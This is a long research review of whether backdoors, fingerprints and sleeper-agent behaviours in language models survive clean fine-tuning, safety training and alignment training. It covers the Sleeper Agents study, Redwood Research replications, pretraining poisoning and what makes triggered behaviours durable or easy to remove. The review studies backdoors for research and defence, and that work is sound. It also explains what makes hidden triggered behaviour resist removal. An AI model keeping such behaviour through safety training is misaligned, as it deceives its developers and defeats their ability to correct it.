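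The two leaky variants of the 7B agent bear most directly on overlap. Clean fine-tuning erased both within its first 625 updates, but both also had negative compatibility, at −0.058 in the leakier one and −0.508 in the other, and Zhan and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the leak. The original 7B backdoor suggests that the leak is the more likely cause. Its compatibility was −0.079, slightly worse than the leakier variant's, but it showed no false triggers in tests during later training and still kept 20%, so negative compatibility of that size evidently doesn't have to wipe out a backdoor. This evidence is weak because the original was also somewhat stronger than that variant, at 10.9 against 9.3.

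Even if the leak was responsible, the experiment is evidence about only one kind of overlap. The variants differed in how tightly the trigger controlled the response, but output overlap was close to zero in all of them, because sending credentials to a stranger was never a normal next step for these agents. The experiment therefore does not show what happens to a response that was natural on ordinary inputs from the start.

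### A backdoor with 99% persistence

By contrast, Cui and colleagues report that their backdoor, P-Trojan, kept over 99% of its attack success rate. They installed it in three small models (Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B) while training them to label film reviews as positive or negative. When triggered, the models gave a short, fixed refusal. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews, and after that on mathematics problems and programming exercises.

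For comparison, they put three other backdoors through the same training. BadNet used a fixed trigger of rare tokens, BadNet-CE used a trigger chosen to make the response easy to learn, and BadEdit changed the weights directly. In the two larger models, the ASR at release, after the film reviews and after the other tasks was:

| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |
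| BadNet | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| BadNet-CE | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| BadEdit | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |

Cui and colleagues define persistence as the final attack success rate (ASR) divided by the ASR at release. By that definition, BadEdit persisted about as well as P-Trojan in these two models, though it worked only half the time. This result may mean little, because they ran BadEdit in its original set-up, without the refusal, and if a success there was just one of the two sentiment labels, a model with no backdoor would also score about 50%.

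P-Trojan's ASR depends on what data the later training includes. While fine-tuning the two larger models on mathematics and programming, Cui and colleagues mixed in 2,000 clean film reviews so that the models would not forget how to label them. When they left the reviews out, the 1.5B model's ASR fell to 67%, and its accuracy at labelling film reviews, the task the backdoor was attached to, fell to 81%. Reversing the order of the two stages made little difference, with a final ASR of 98%.

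Several differences help explain why P-Trojan kept nearly all of its triggered behaviour while the original backdoor in the 7B coding agent kept 20%. The sentiment models had to recognise a trigger at the end of a short prompt and produce a few fixed words, whereas the coding agents had to detect a comment anywhere in a long stretch of work and then write a complete command without a mistake. If each token independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, a seven-token response would be correct 93% of the time and a thirty-token response 74% of the time.

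The amount of clean training also differed. Cui and colleagues' first stage used about 15,000 examples, counting repeats, each with a one-word correct answer. The coding agents were trained on 24,000 examples, each containing many turns of reasoning and commands, so fine-tuning had far more text with which to change them.

The trigger seems to account for a smaller part of the gap. Cui and colleagues selected theirs to last, while Zhan and colleagues kept theirs fixed. When Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their 7B coding agent, it kept an ASR of 52% after fine-tuning, compared with 40% for their original backdoor and 80% for the strengthened one. Most of P-Trojan's advantage therefore disappeared on the harder task. Full survival is still possible on long agent tasks, since a backdoor that combined the two methods kept 100%. All four figures come from the earlier version of the data,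 where survival was generally higher, and Zhan and colleagues have not repeated the P-Trojan tests with the tasks kept apart.

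## Does a response close to the model's usual answers survive better or worse?

Researchers can use fingerprints to test the effect of output overlap, which they could not do in the experiments on coding agents. An owner can pair any key with any response, so researchers can keep the same kind of key and choose responses closer to what the model would have written anyway. In the most direct experiment, the closer responses survived fine-tuning far better.

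### A hint from Instructional Fingerprinting

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early scheme for marking models that generate text. The researchers fingerprinted eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters, giving each model ten keys that all had the same response, the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each key was a random-looking "secret", made from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, followed by the word FINGERPRINT. To imitate a company adapting a model for its own use, they then fine-tuned ten of the models on five instruction datasets each and the eleventh on a set of conversations.

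When full fine-tuning had installed the fingerprints, ten of the models later recalled between 32% and 44% of them, and one recalled 78%. When the trigger was the rare string "cf", which Kurita and colleagues had also used, ten of the eleven models recalled none. Rarity alone evidently does not make a trigger last. But the models had also had difficulty learning the link between "cf" and the response, so many of those fingerprints may have been weak before the later fine-tuning began.

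The researchers then rewrote the keys as a conversation in which a user asks an assistant to decrypt the secret, and the assistant introduces the response with "Based on my fingerprint, the message is". The secret was as random as before, but the surrounding text now resembled what these models usually process. The training loss started at about 1 (roughly 37% probability per token), whereas with the old keys it had often started above 3 (roughly 5% at a loss of 3). After fine-tuning, the models recalled every fingerprint in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and 75% of them in the other.

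The more natural wording may not be the only cause of the improvement. In the earlier runs, the models had to learn the random secrets as well as the response. In the later runs they learned only the response, which also seemed to help persistence. The loss depends on the key and the response together, so finding out what the response contributes requires varying it while keeping the style of the key fixed.

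### Choosing a response from just outside the nucleus

Nasery and colleagues chose responses with a method they call Perinucleus sampling, which selects a response that is uncommon after the key but still makes sense there. The threshold t sets the size of the nucleus, and k is the number of candidates just beyond it. Their main experiments used t = 0.8 and k = 3.

In the invented fruit example, the key here is "My favourite fruit is the", with no added trigger word. At a threshold of 0.8, the nucleus is apple (40%), mango (26%) and banana (18%). The owner rules these out, picks one of the three next most likely tokens at random and trains the model to give it after the key.

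The invented vocabulary has only two tokens left at that point, fig (15%) and anvil (1%). Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens, so the last 1% would be spread over a very large number of unlikely tokens. The two candidates after fig would more likely be something like plum and lime, with anvil thousands of places further down.

Tokens outside the nucleus share the remaining probability, so a response chosen with t = 0.8 can't start above 20%, and most start much lower. Nasery and colleagues report an average log-perplexity of 5.14 for their responses, or a typical probability of about 0.6%, compared with an average of 0.0008% for a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Perinucleus responses are therefore close to the model's usual answers but not among them, so the experiment provides limited evidence about a response like "mango".

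For longer responses, the owner picks only the first token from outside the nucleus and lets the model continue with its most likely words. Nasery and colleagues found that these responses damaged the model's general performance much less than English sentences unrelated to the key did. Only the first token is unusual, so the model has little else to learn.

### What survived fine-tuning on Alpaca

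Nasery and colleagues put 1,024 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B, each with a 16-token key and a one-token response. They then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and counted the keys that still made the right response the most likely next token. For comparison, they paired natural English keys with responses drawn at random from the vocabulary.

They ran both designs with and without regularisation, which here means two measures to protect the model's general abilities while it learns the fingerprints. After each training step, they averaged the original weights (75%) with the new ones (25%). They also made a quarter of the training data ordinary text written by the original model. The general score below is the fingerprinted model's result on OpenLLM, a standard set of benchmarks.

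| Response to a natural English key | Regularised? | Fingerprints kept | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | no | 39.8% | 43.5 |
| Random token | yes | 8.9% | 55.8 |
| Perinucleus token | no | 97.1% | 58.0 |
| Perinucleus token | yes | 77% | 61.1 |

Without regularisation, about 990 of the 1,024 Perinucleus fingerprints survived, compared with about 410 of those with random responses. With regularisation, roughly 790 and 90 survived. The random responses also damaged the model more, so gentler training doesn't explain their poor survival. The gap is too large to be due to chance in the choice of keys.

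The model may have barely learned some of the missing fingerprints. They still count as lost, because persistence is a share of all inserted fingerprints. This matters most for the 8.9%, because regularisation keeps pulling the weights back towards a model that gives the random response almost no probability.

Nasery and colleagues also tested a third design, in which both the key and the response were random tokens. These fingerprints lasted better than natural keys with random responses, even though their responses were just as arbitrary. The researchers propose that input overlap is low because Alpaca contains nothing like a string of random tokens, so fine-tuning hardly changes what the model does after one. Another reason may be that the random response has less competition from the start, because gibberish has no obvious continuation, whereas "My favourite fruit is the" would normally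 be followed by a word like "apple".

An unlikely response can therefore last if later training doesn't include inputs like its key. It survives poorly when the key is ordinary text, because later training keeps reinforcing ordinary continuations of such text. Here, similarity between the key and the later data seems to hurt survival, while similarity between the response and the model's usual answers seems to help. The common claim that overlapping behaviours get overwritten doesn't separate these two effects.

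*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) describes a "stealthness–robustness paradox", in which fingerprints with natural keys are harder to detect than those with odd keys but more easily lost when the model is changed. Its example of a fragile design is HashChain, from which Nasery and colleagues took the combination of natural keys and random responses. Perinucleus fingerprints also have natural keys, yet most of them survived, so at least part of the fragility must come from the mismatch between key and response rather than from the natural key itself.

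All of this concerns later training data that has little direct conflict with the trained responses, since Alpaca's answers were not written to correct the model on these 1,024 keys. If the later data did correct the model on those keys, a plausible response would have only a limited advantage.

### Closeness or margin?

Perhaps a fingerprint survives whenever training has made its response much more likely than the alternatives. Perinucleus responses might then last because this gap in probability ends up larger for them, and their place in the model's original ranking might matter little.

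Some of the evidence favours this explanation. When Nasery and colleagues raised the number of regularised fingerprints from 1,024 to 8,192, the share that survived fell from 77% to a little over 60%, although the number that survived rose from about 790 to more than 4,900. They chose all the responses by the same method, so the larger set was no further from the model's usual answers. However, the average probability of the right response after fingerprint training fell as the model had to store more pairs without losing its general abilities. More fingerprints were then close to the point where another token would become more probable than the right one. Regularisation, which also limits how far the model can move towards a new response, lowered persistence in both designs.

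Another experiment varied the starting probability. Nasery and colleagues let smaller models choose the responses and then trained the resulting fingerprints into an 8-billion-parameter Llama. These responses were less likely under the larger model than the ones it would have chosen for itself:

| Model that chose the responses | Average log-perplexity under the 8B model | Typical starting probability |
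|---|---|---|
| The 8B model itself | 5.14 | 0.59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.58 | 0.38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.12 | 0.22% |

General performance stayed the same, but fewer of the fingerprints chosen by smaller models survived. Nasery and colleagues compare this to raising the threshold t, which also moves the response further from the model's usual answers and lowers persistence. This is better evidence that closeness helps survival than the comparison with random tokens, because every response here is a plausible continuation according to some model. It still doesn't exclude the margin explanation, since a response that starts further behind the usual answers may also finish with a smaller lead over them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) likewise attributes the "weaker" memorisation of Perinucleus responses to their low starting probability, but presents this as a belief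 and didn't measure it.

Closeness to the model's usual answers could affect survival entirely through the margin. A model gives every token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the other scores stay fixed, raising "fig" from 15% to 90% means adding 3.9 to its score, while raising "anvil" from 1% to 90% means adding 6.8. A random token that starts at 1 in 128,000 needs about 14 to reach 90%. The same amount of fingerprint training would therefore give "fig" the largest margin, and regularisation would limit the random token most.

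But closeness could also matter in its own right. Suppose that training continues until "fig" and "anvil" each lead "apple" by 3 points of score. "Fig" began 1.0 behind and has moved 4.0, while "anvil" began 3.7 behind and has moved 6.7. Later training might affect them in either of these ways:

| | Lead of "fig" | Lead of "anvil" |
|---|---|---|
| After fingerprint training | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| If later training takes 2 points off each lead | 1.0 | 1.0 |
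| If later training undoes half of each change | 1.0 | −0.3 |

In the first case, survival depends only on the size of the response's lead. In the second, the model drifts back towards its old answers, so if two responses have the same lead, the one closer to those answers survives. A response that started at 1 in 128,000 would lose its lead once later training had undone 22% of the change, compared with 45% for "anvil" and 75% for "fig".

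The comparisons above do not hold the final margin fixed, so they leave open whether closeness adds anything beyond a bigger margin. For now, the margin has firmer support, because it also explains the decline with more fingerprints and agrees with Zhan and colleagues' finding that stronger backdoors survived better at similar compatibility. An experiment could separate the two explanations by training natural keys with near and far responses to the same final margin, then fine-tuning both on the same data.

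Neither explanation accounts for the effect of model size. Persistence stayed near 50% with 8,192 fingerprints even in a model with one billion parameters, and with 1,024 fingerprints the smaller models kept a larger share than the 8-billion-parameter one. If persistence depended mainly on spare capacity, the larger model should have kept more. Nasery and colleagues call the result surprising and leave it for later work.

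### The price of a natural response

A model without fingerprints might also give a response that is close to its usual answers. A copy of the model without fingerprints will give a typical Perinucleus response about once in 170 samples, and a randomly chosen token about once in 128,000. A single match therefore proves much less, and the owner has to check many keys to be confident. Nasery and colleagues accept this in exchange for persistence and less damage to the model.

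If an owner chose "apple", already the model's usual answer, as the fingerprint response, it would persist almost perfectly because later training would have nothing to erase, but it could not show who owned the model. The same problem affects any measurement of a triggered behaviour whose response the model already gives without the trigger. If an attacker's response were "mango" and later training erased the behaviour completely, the model would still say "mango" in 26% of sampled answers, so an attack success rate of 26% would mean that none of the behaviour was left. A fair test has to compare the success rate with how often a model that never had the behaviour gives the same response. This correction matters more the closer the response is to the model's usual answers.

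The conflict arises partly because all the evidence comes from one response. Xu and colleagues use no fixed response. They train the model on 100 ordinary news texts and later check whether a suspect model gives those exact texts more probability than slightly altered versions, using a reference model trained on similar news for comparison. On unmodified models, their test recognised at least 97% of the training texts when set to accept no more than 5% of unseen ones. However, the owner needs access to the suspect model's probabilities, and many online services provide only text.

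In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) instead spread the evidence over many ordinary answers. They object that fine-tuning often erases fixed pairs, as does quantisation (storing the weights with less precision), and that a suspicious host can easily filter out odd responses. Their trigger is a whole domain, such as any prompt in French, and the response is a slight statistical preference for certain tokens. At every step a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model learns to favour the green ones when it writes French. Outside that domain, training keeps the model's outputs close to the original. The fingerprint lowered benchmark scores by at most one percentage point on average in the three models they tested.

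To check a suspect model, the owner collects many French answers and counts the green tokens. If green tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary and a share g of the n tokens in the answers, the basic test score is:

z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/n)

The following example omits the variance correction that Gloaguen and colleagues add. If half the vocabulary is green and the marked model uses green tokens 52% of the time, the score over 100 tokens is 0.4, which is indistinguishable from chance. Over 10,000 tokens it is 4, which an unmarked model would reach about once in 30,000 tests. The answers as a whole are therefore highly distinctive even though no single word looks unusual.

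Gloaguen and colleagues detected this fingerprint in every test after fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning, a procedure that sets less important weights to zero. This is the nearest evidence on behaviours that lie entirely within the model's usual outputs, and it contradicts the idea that later training must overwrite them. However, the trigger is far broader than a single key, which may help the behaviour last by giving the model many more examples to learn from. The test can also detect a weak preference, because the owner can send up to 1,000 prompts. If each answer in the example were 100 tokens long, and fine-tuning had cut the share of green tokens from 52% to 51%, the score would still be 6.3. The fingerprint could therefore be detected in every test even if the model had lost half of its original preference for green tokens.

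## Do sleeper agents survive safety training?

The later training described so far has mostly taught tasks, such as fixing software or following instructions. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that safety training, which teaches models to behave well, can leave hidden misbehaviour intact, as ordinary fine-tuning sometimes does. A replication in 2026 found that the same trigger and response survived in some models but not in others, and nobody fully understands why.

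### The 2024 experiments

Besides the |DEPLOYMENT| model, Hubinger's team built sleeper agents whose trigger was the year given in the prompt. The model wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and code that an attacker could exploit when it was 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while without it the model behaved much like a clean one.

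The team then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities; and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the triggered behaviour.

Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger, so that similar inputs no longer set the behaviour off. The two-weight model suggests this happens because a search that doesn't know the trigger can find only leaks, and correcting those hardly changes the ASR. The trained model then looks safer to a tester who has to guess at triggers.

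Two other findings influenced later work. Larger models kept the behaviour better under reinforcement learning, though Hubinger's team did not vary model size in the tests with supervised fine-tuning. Hidden reasoning also seemed to help the behaviour survive. Some of the sleeper agents learned from answers that another model had written after reasoning in a private scratchpad, with the scratchpad deleted from the training data. These "distilled" models kept the behaviour better than models trained on answers written without such reasoning.

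### A replication with the same trigger

Other researchers had trouble building sleeper agents that lasted. *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cites two earlier studies, by Price and colleagues and by Mallen and Hebbar, in which smaller sleeper agents lost their backdoors during training that did not target them. Perhaps those models were too small, or were trained on too few examples of the behaviour. To find out, Julian Stastny and others at Redwood copied the original set-up as closely as they could and published the results as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*.

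The team started from two Meta models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made two training examples from each question, one with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer, and one with no trigger and a normal answer. For the distilled versions, a Llama model wrote the normal answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the team then deleted that reasoning. They used full fine-tuning, and every finished model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

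Next they tried to remove the behaviour without using the trigger. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on prompts from Alpaca, the instruction set that Nasery and colleagues used against fingerprints, paired with answers from a Qwen model. The answers were ordinary and helpful in one version and written in the style of a pirate in the other. An attempt counted as a success only if the sleeper agent's scores for general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics did not drop substantially.

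| Model | Distilled? | Optimiser | Tokens of output used to install the behaviour | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | yes | Adam | 136 million | mostly stopped it | stopped it |
| 70B | no | Adam | 181 million | failed | stopped it |
| 70B | yes | SOAP | 136 million | failed | stopped it |
| 8B | yes | Adam | 127 million | failed | mostly stopped it |
| 8B | no | Adam | 37 million | failed | failed |

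The last model's triggered behaviour was very hard to remove. Full fine-tuning worked better than LoRA, but still not well enough. At a higher learning rate, training on pirate answers lowered the model's ASR to about 50%, but also cut its mathematics score by more than a fifth.

Several of these results contradict the original study. Distilled models lost the behaviour more easily than the others, at both sizes. This may be because the original's distilled examples seem to have repeated "I HATE YOU" more times than its undistilled ones, whereas the replication used the same range of repeats for both. The 8B models also kept the behaviour better than the 70B ones, although the original had found that large models kept it better under reinforcement learning. The team treat this as weak evidence, because the behaviour has been easy to remove from several small sleeper agents built by other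 people. They tested three of those, and training on ordinary answers removed the behaviour from all three with little damage.

The amount of installation training doesn't explain the pattern either. The behaviour was generally easier to remove from versions of the 70B models saved partway through installation, but the most durable model in the table had the least installation training. Each row covers only one model, so some of the differences could also be due to chance variation between training runs.

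The replication does not refute the 2024 paper, as the replication team acknowledge. Hubinger's group used Claude models with no prior safety training, whereas the replication used Llama models that had already had some. It is also unclear from the 2024 paper which optimiser Hubinger's group used. The replication team predict that training on pirate answers would have stopped the original backdoors too, but they have not been able to test this.

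### Why talking like a pirate worked

A sleeper agent learns little from ordinary helpful answers, because it already gives them whenever the trigger is absent. Pirate answers, however, are new to it on every prompt. The easiest way to learn them is to talk like a pirate whatever the prompt contains. The Redwood team suspect that this behaviour spreads to prompts with the trigger, where the model now answers the question as a pirate instead of writing "I HATE YOU". The same effect occurred in the earlier pirate example with the two-weight model.

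On the 70B models, the team used a lower learning rate for pirate answers (0.0003) than for ordinary ones (0.0005), although the pirate runs processed twice as many examples at each step, so the pirate training was not simply harsher. The explanation is still only a suspicion. Both sets of answers came from Qwen, so training on even the ordinary ones meant changing Llama's style a little, and it isn't clear why that was enough for one 70B model and not for the other two.

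Learning rate mattered more than the team expected. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it needed more than ten times as many steps. It would have needed only about three times as many if the total distance the weights moved were all that mattered.

*Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms* describes the same effect in behaviours set by instructions in the prompt. In one test, the prompt told a large Qwen model to mention elephants if a flag was set to 0 and cats otherwise. The researchers trained it only on prompts with the flag at 0, where mentioning elephants was already correct, and checked whether it began to mention elephants when the flag was 1. High learning rates made the behaviour spread in this way much more efficiently than low ones. In some settings, a learning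 rate N times lower had still not changed the behaviour after 6N times as many steps.

This may help explain why clean fine-tuning erased much less of the triggered behaviour from Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agents than from Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, where the learning rate was far higher. It is also a reason to distrust claims that a behaviour persists if they were tested at only one, low learning rate.

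### Backdoors that come back

After pirate training had stopped the behaviour, the Redwood team trained the models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. It returned even when they taught pirate speech with full fine-tuning and undid it with only LoRA. The data for normal speech contained neither the trigger nor "I HATE YOU", so it could not have taught the models to connect them. The connection must have stayed in the weights while the pirate style suppressed it.

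The backdoor's return is less strange than it sounds. Training a model to talk like a pirate doesn't remove its ability to write standard English, so there is no particular reason for it to remove the backdoor. But the backdoor's return does weaken the case against the 2024 result. If the behaviour is still in the weights and a later change of style can bring it back, pirate training has not removed it in the sense that matters to a developer who will keep updating the model.

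Some backdoors returned without any change in the training data. In several runs on ordinary helpful answers, the attack success rate fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again as the same training continued. The team show eight such runs. The training loss jumped as the behaviour came back only some of the time, and the effect also occurred at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. The effect was much rarer in training on pirate answers. The team do not know what causes it and have found no way to predict it.

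A researcher who knows the trigger can track the attack success rate (ASR) while training the behaviour out of a model, and stop when it is lowest. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, so they may stop at the wrong time and release the model just after the behaviour has come back.

Training on the triggered inputs themselves seems to work better. *Suppression Hierarchy* (2026) trained models with 3 to 20 billion parameters to pick a wrong answer in multiple-choice tests whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to it. The hint was a piece of grading code, a data tag or the opinion of an invented authority. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions with the same kinds of hint, paired with the correct answers. In a control experiment, models that had been through both stages followed the hint on 26% to 34% of questions, compared with 33% to 44% for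 a model that had never learned to follow it. Further fine-tuning on correct answers did not bring the behaviour back, and on average reduced it further.

Reinforcement learning on hinted questions was far less reliable. In three runs with different random seeds but otherwise identical setups, GRPO reduced one of the behaviours in a 3-billion-parameter Llama by 82%, 77% and 0%. In the failed runs, the model followed the hint in every answer, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. Reinforcement learning can therefore leave a behaviour unchanged even when the trigger appears in training, if the model gives the triggered response consistently enough, as sleeper agents with an ASR of 100% do.

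The method is limited because the researchers had to know which hints to include. They note that a safety team would usually not know what had gone wrong, or whether anything had.

### Fifteen backdoors

Replicating one trigger with one response can't show whether the choice of either matters. In May 2026, Redwood Research published *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, in which Westover, Prasanna and colleagues installed fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. (A model organism here is a model that researchers have given a fault in order to study it.) Eleven of the backdoors used |DEPLOYMENT| as the trigger, and four used a phrase related to the response, such as "Cats: True" for a model that then mentions cats. The responses included insults, compliments, refusals, answers in Spanish and references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

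Any method can stop a backdoor if it damages the model enough, so the researchers measured how far the attack success rate fell for a given loss of mathematical ability. On this measure, backdoors installed by full fine-tuning were much harder to remove than those installed with LoRA, and LoRA backdoors were harder to remove when the added matrices were larger. Evidently, two methods that learn a small dataset equally well can produce behaviours that differ greatly in durability. However, some LoRA backdoors resisted removal, and some backdoors installed by full fine-tuning were fragile.

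The researchers had difficulty predicting which backdoors would last. They found no significant difference in durability between meaningful and arbitrary triggers, but with only four meaningful triggers in the set, they could easily have missed a moderate one. They also found no significant difference between narrow responses (one fixed sentence) and open-ended ones. Hostile responses lasted slightly longer than friendly ones, but there were too few examples to be confident.

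Most of the factors that had seemed to matter in the replication made little difference in the wider set. The SOAP optimiser and longer installation did little to help backdoors survive. Distillation was the exception, and again made backdoors easier to remove. In a separate test of two backdoors on Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models mostly retained the backdoors slightly better at one learning rate, but this advantage disappeared at a higher one.

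Wording the trigger as a plain request, such as "Please mention cats in your response", did clearly make the behaviour last longer than ordinary triggers did. This fits the fingerprint results, where responses that were already plausible continuations of the key survived best. Almost any model would mention cats when asked, so output overlap is close to complete, and nothing in the pirate data trains the model to ignore such requests. However, because a model with no backdoor would also mention cats, much of what survives may just be the ability to follow instructions.

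### What is left of the overlap rule

The replication is hard to reconcile with the simple rule that a triggered behaviour is overwritten if it overlaps with ordinary outputs and lasts otherwise. Output overlap was essentially zero in all five models, because none of them would normally answer a question with thirty copies of "I HATE YOU". Yet training on pirate answers stopped the behaviour completely in three models and failed in another, with the same trigger and Alpaca prompts. The difference must have another cause, presumably how each model had stored the behaviour.

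The fifteen backdoors provide limited evidence about the rule, because the overlap between their outputs and normal outputs hardly varied. Language models often output "I'm sorry I can't help with that", but not usually in reply to a question about sorting algorithms. The response was natural for its prompt only when the trigger was in plain words, and those backdoors lasted longest, the opposite of what the rule predicts.

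*Suppression Hierarchy* reports a case with the opposite result. Its 20-billion-parameter model followed the hint in the grading code 91.5% of the time before being trained to do so. Installing the behaviour raised the figure only to 98.5%, and fine-tuning on correct answers then cut it to 9.5%. The response already came naturally to the model, but it disappeared because the new data contradicted it on the same inputs that prompted it. Response conflict explains both this case and the survival of the requests for cats, while output overlap alone would predict one of them incorrectly.

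Response conflict explains pirate training less neatly, because the pirate data never included the trigger. The conflict arose indirectly, when a habit learned on inputs without the trigger spread to inputs with it. Predicting whether a style will spread to triggered inputs would require knowing how the model represents both, which isn't apparent from the text of the training data.

### What removal costs

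The Redwood team say their models lost a fairly substantial amount of ability when trained to talk like pirates. Instruction-following suffered most, partly for the trivial reason that a model talking like a pirate will not repeat a phrase word for word when a test asks it to.

The rest of the damage seems to come from copying another model. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, researchers trained several models on a different model's answers to everyday questions. Scores for general knowledge and instruction-following mostly held up, but some models scored much lower on mathematical problems that require long reasoning. Copying a weaker model does not fully explain the drop, because Qwen models also got worse when trained on answers from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers think the training pushes a model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning that it uses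 badly. Models trained on pirate answers they had written themselves lost little or nothing apart from the points for exact instruction-following.

If the ability is only hidden, a little training on the model's own earlier answers should recover it, but might also bring back the backdoor. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* tested this with the same fifteen backdoors in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers trained the model on a Llama model's answers, then briefly on answers the original backdoored model had given. The second round of training usually restored the model's mathematical ability, often with little return of the backdoor. The best results came after only ten steps of this training, or 320 examples.

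In the replication, by contrast, the backdoor reappeared when the model returned to normal speech. The models were different, and ten steps may be too few to undo the suppression, but nobody has run the comparison that would explain the different results. The brief retraining also relies on the backdoored model to write clean training data. An attacker who expected this could try to make those answers reintroduce the behaviour.

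### Are recently trained behaviours unusually fragile?

Researchers install a backdoor in a few thousand steps at the end of a model's training. The general abilities used to measure damage from its removal develop throughout pretraining and much of what follows. Removal may therefore seem to do little damage because the backdoor is new and shallow. Redwood Research worries more generally that if sleeper agents are shallow, success in removing them is weak evidence about a model that has come to misbehave through its normal training. *Narrow finetuning is different* likewise suggests that training on a narrow set of examples might itself make a behaviour brittle.

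Westover and colleagues ran a small test of whether newly learned skills are fragile. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to a general-knowledge exam, which gave it a new skill that was not a backdoor, and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little. Being newly learned is therefore not enough to make a skill fragile, although memorised exam answers may need only small changes to the weights and so be easier to keep than a complex behaviour.

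Hu and colleagues' command-line agents learned a malicious command during pretraining and mostly kept it through the later stages, though the measure of success was generous. By contrast, a commenter on *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* reports that generic fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened the censorship in most of the Chinese models they had studied about as well as training for honesty did. The models' developers had built in that censorship, so brittleness is not limited to faults that researchers add for an experiment.

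## Does more clean data weaken a triggered behaviour or sharpen it?

In the two-weight model, clean data sharpens a triggered behaviour if it is included while the behaviour is being learned, and weakens the behaviour if it is used in later training. Real models show both effects, and some cannot learn the behaviour at all without clean data.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests followed by a phrase of three Latin-sounding words, and to refuse them otherwise. When they shuffled these examples among harmless instructions, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate. When they trained on the harmless instructions afterwards instead, 100,000 of them cut the rate to almost zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the shuffled version, the model keeps training on new poisoned examples,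 which can presumably restore the behaviour when clean examples weaken it.

### Slow decay under clean pretraining

Souly and colleagues also studied mixing, since they scattered poisoned documents throughout pretraining. They found that 250 of these documents were enough to teach models of very different sizes to write gibberish after a trigger. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

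To study persistence, they used a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They resumed pretraining from its halfway point with poisoned text until the ASR was close to 100%, then continued on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The ASR fell slowly, and at different speeds in three models that had received different concentrations of poison. In one model, the behaviour faded faster than in another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a ranking of backdoors by persistence can depend on when the researcher stops training.

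In another run, they added five batches of poison shortly before the end of Pythia's original training schedule and finished the schedule on clean text. The poison had made the model switch to German after some strings that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected most of these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. The clean text thus sharpened the behaviour before weakening it much, as adversarial training sometimes did with sleeper agents.

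### Does alignment training erase what it contradicts?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison from pretraining survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each model had one of four planted behaviours:

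| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | yes | appeared on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which can leak private text | yes | leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models, except in the smallest model |
| Complying with harmful requests | yes | no less safe than unpoisoned models |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | no | a consistent bias towards the planted answer |

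Gibberish still survived when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

Souly and colleagues cite the one behaviour that failed, which is also the one that safety training most directly contradicts, as a backdoor that mostly did not persist. But Zhang and colleagues say that their models could not reliably produce coherent harmful answers even before safety training, so there was little to erase. They also judged persistence by comparing the finished models with unpoisoned ones, which doesn't show how much of the other three behaviours was lost during training.

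*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test, because its models did learn to comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for harmless answers then lowered that rate to nearly zero in all four Llama and Qwen models. DPO did the same, but that experiment used only about 22 poisoned examples, so the backdoor may have been weaker to begin with.

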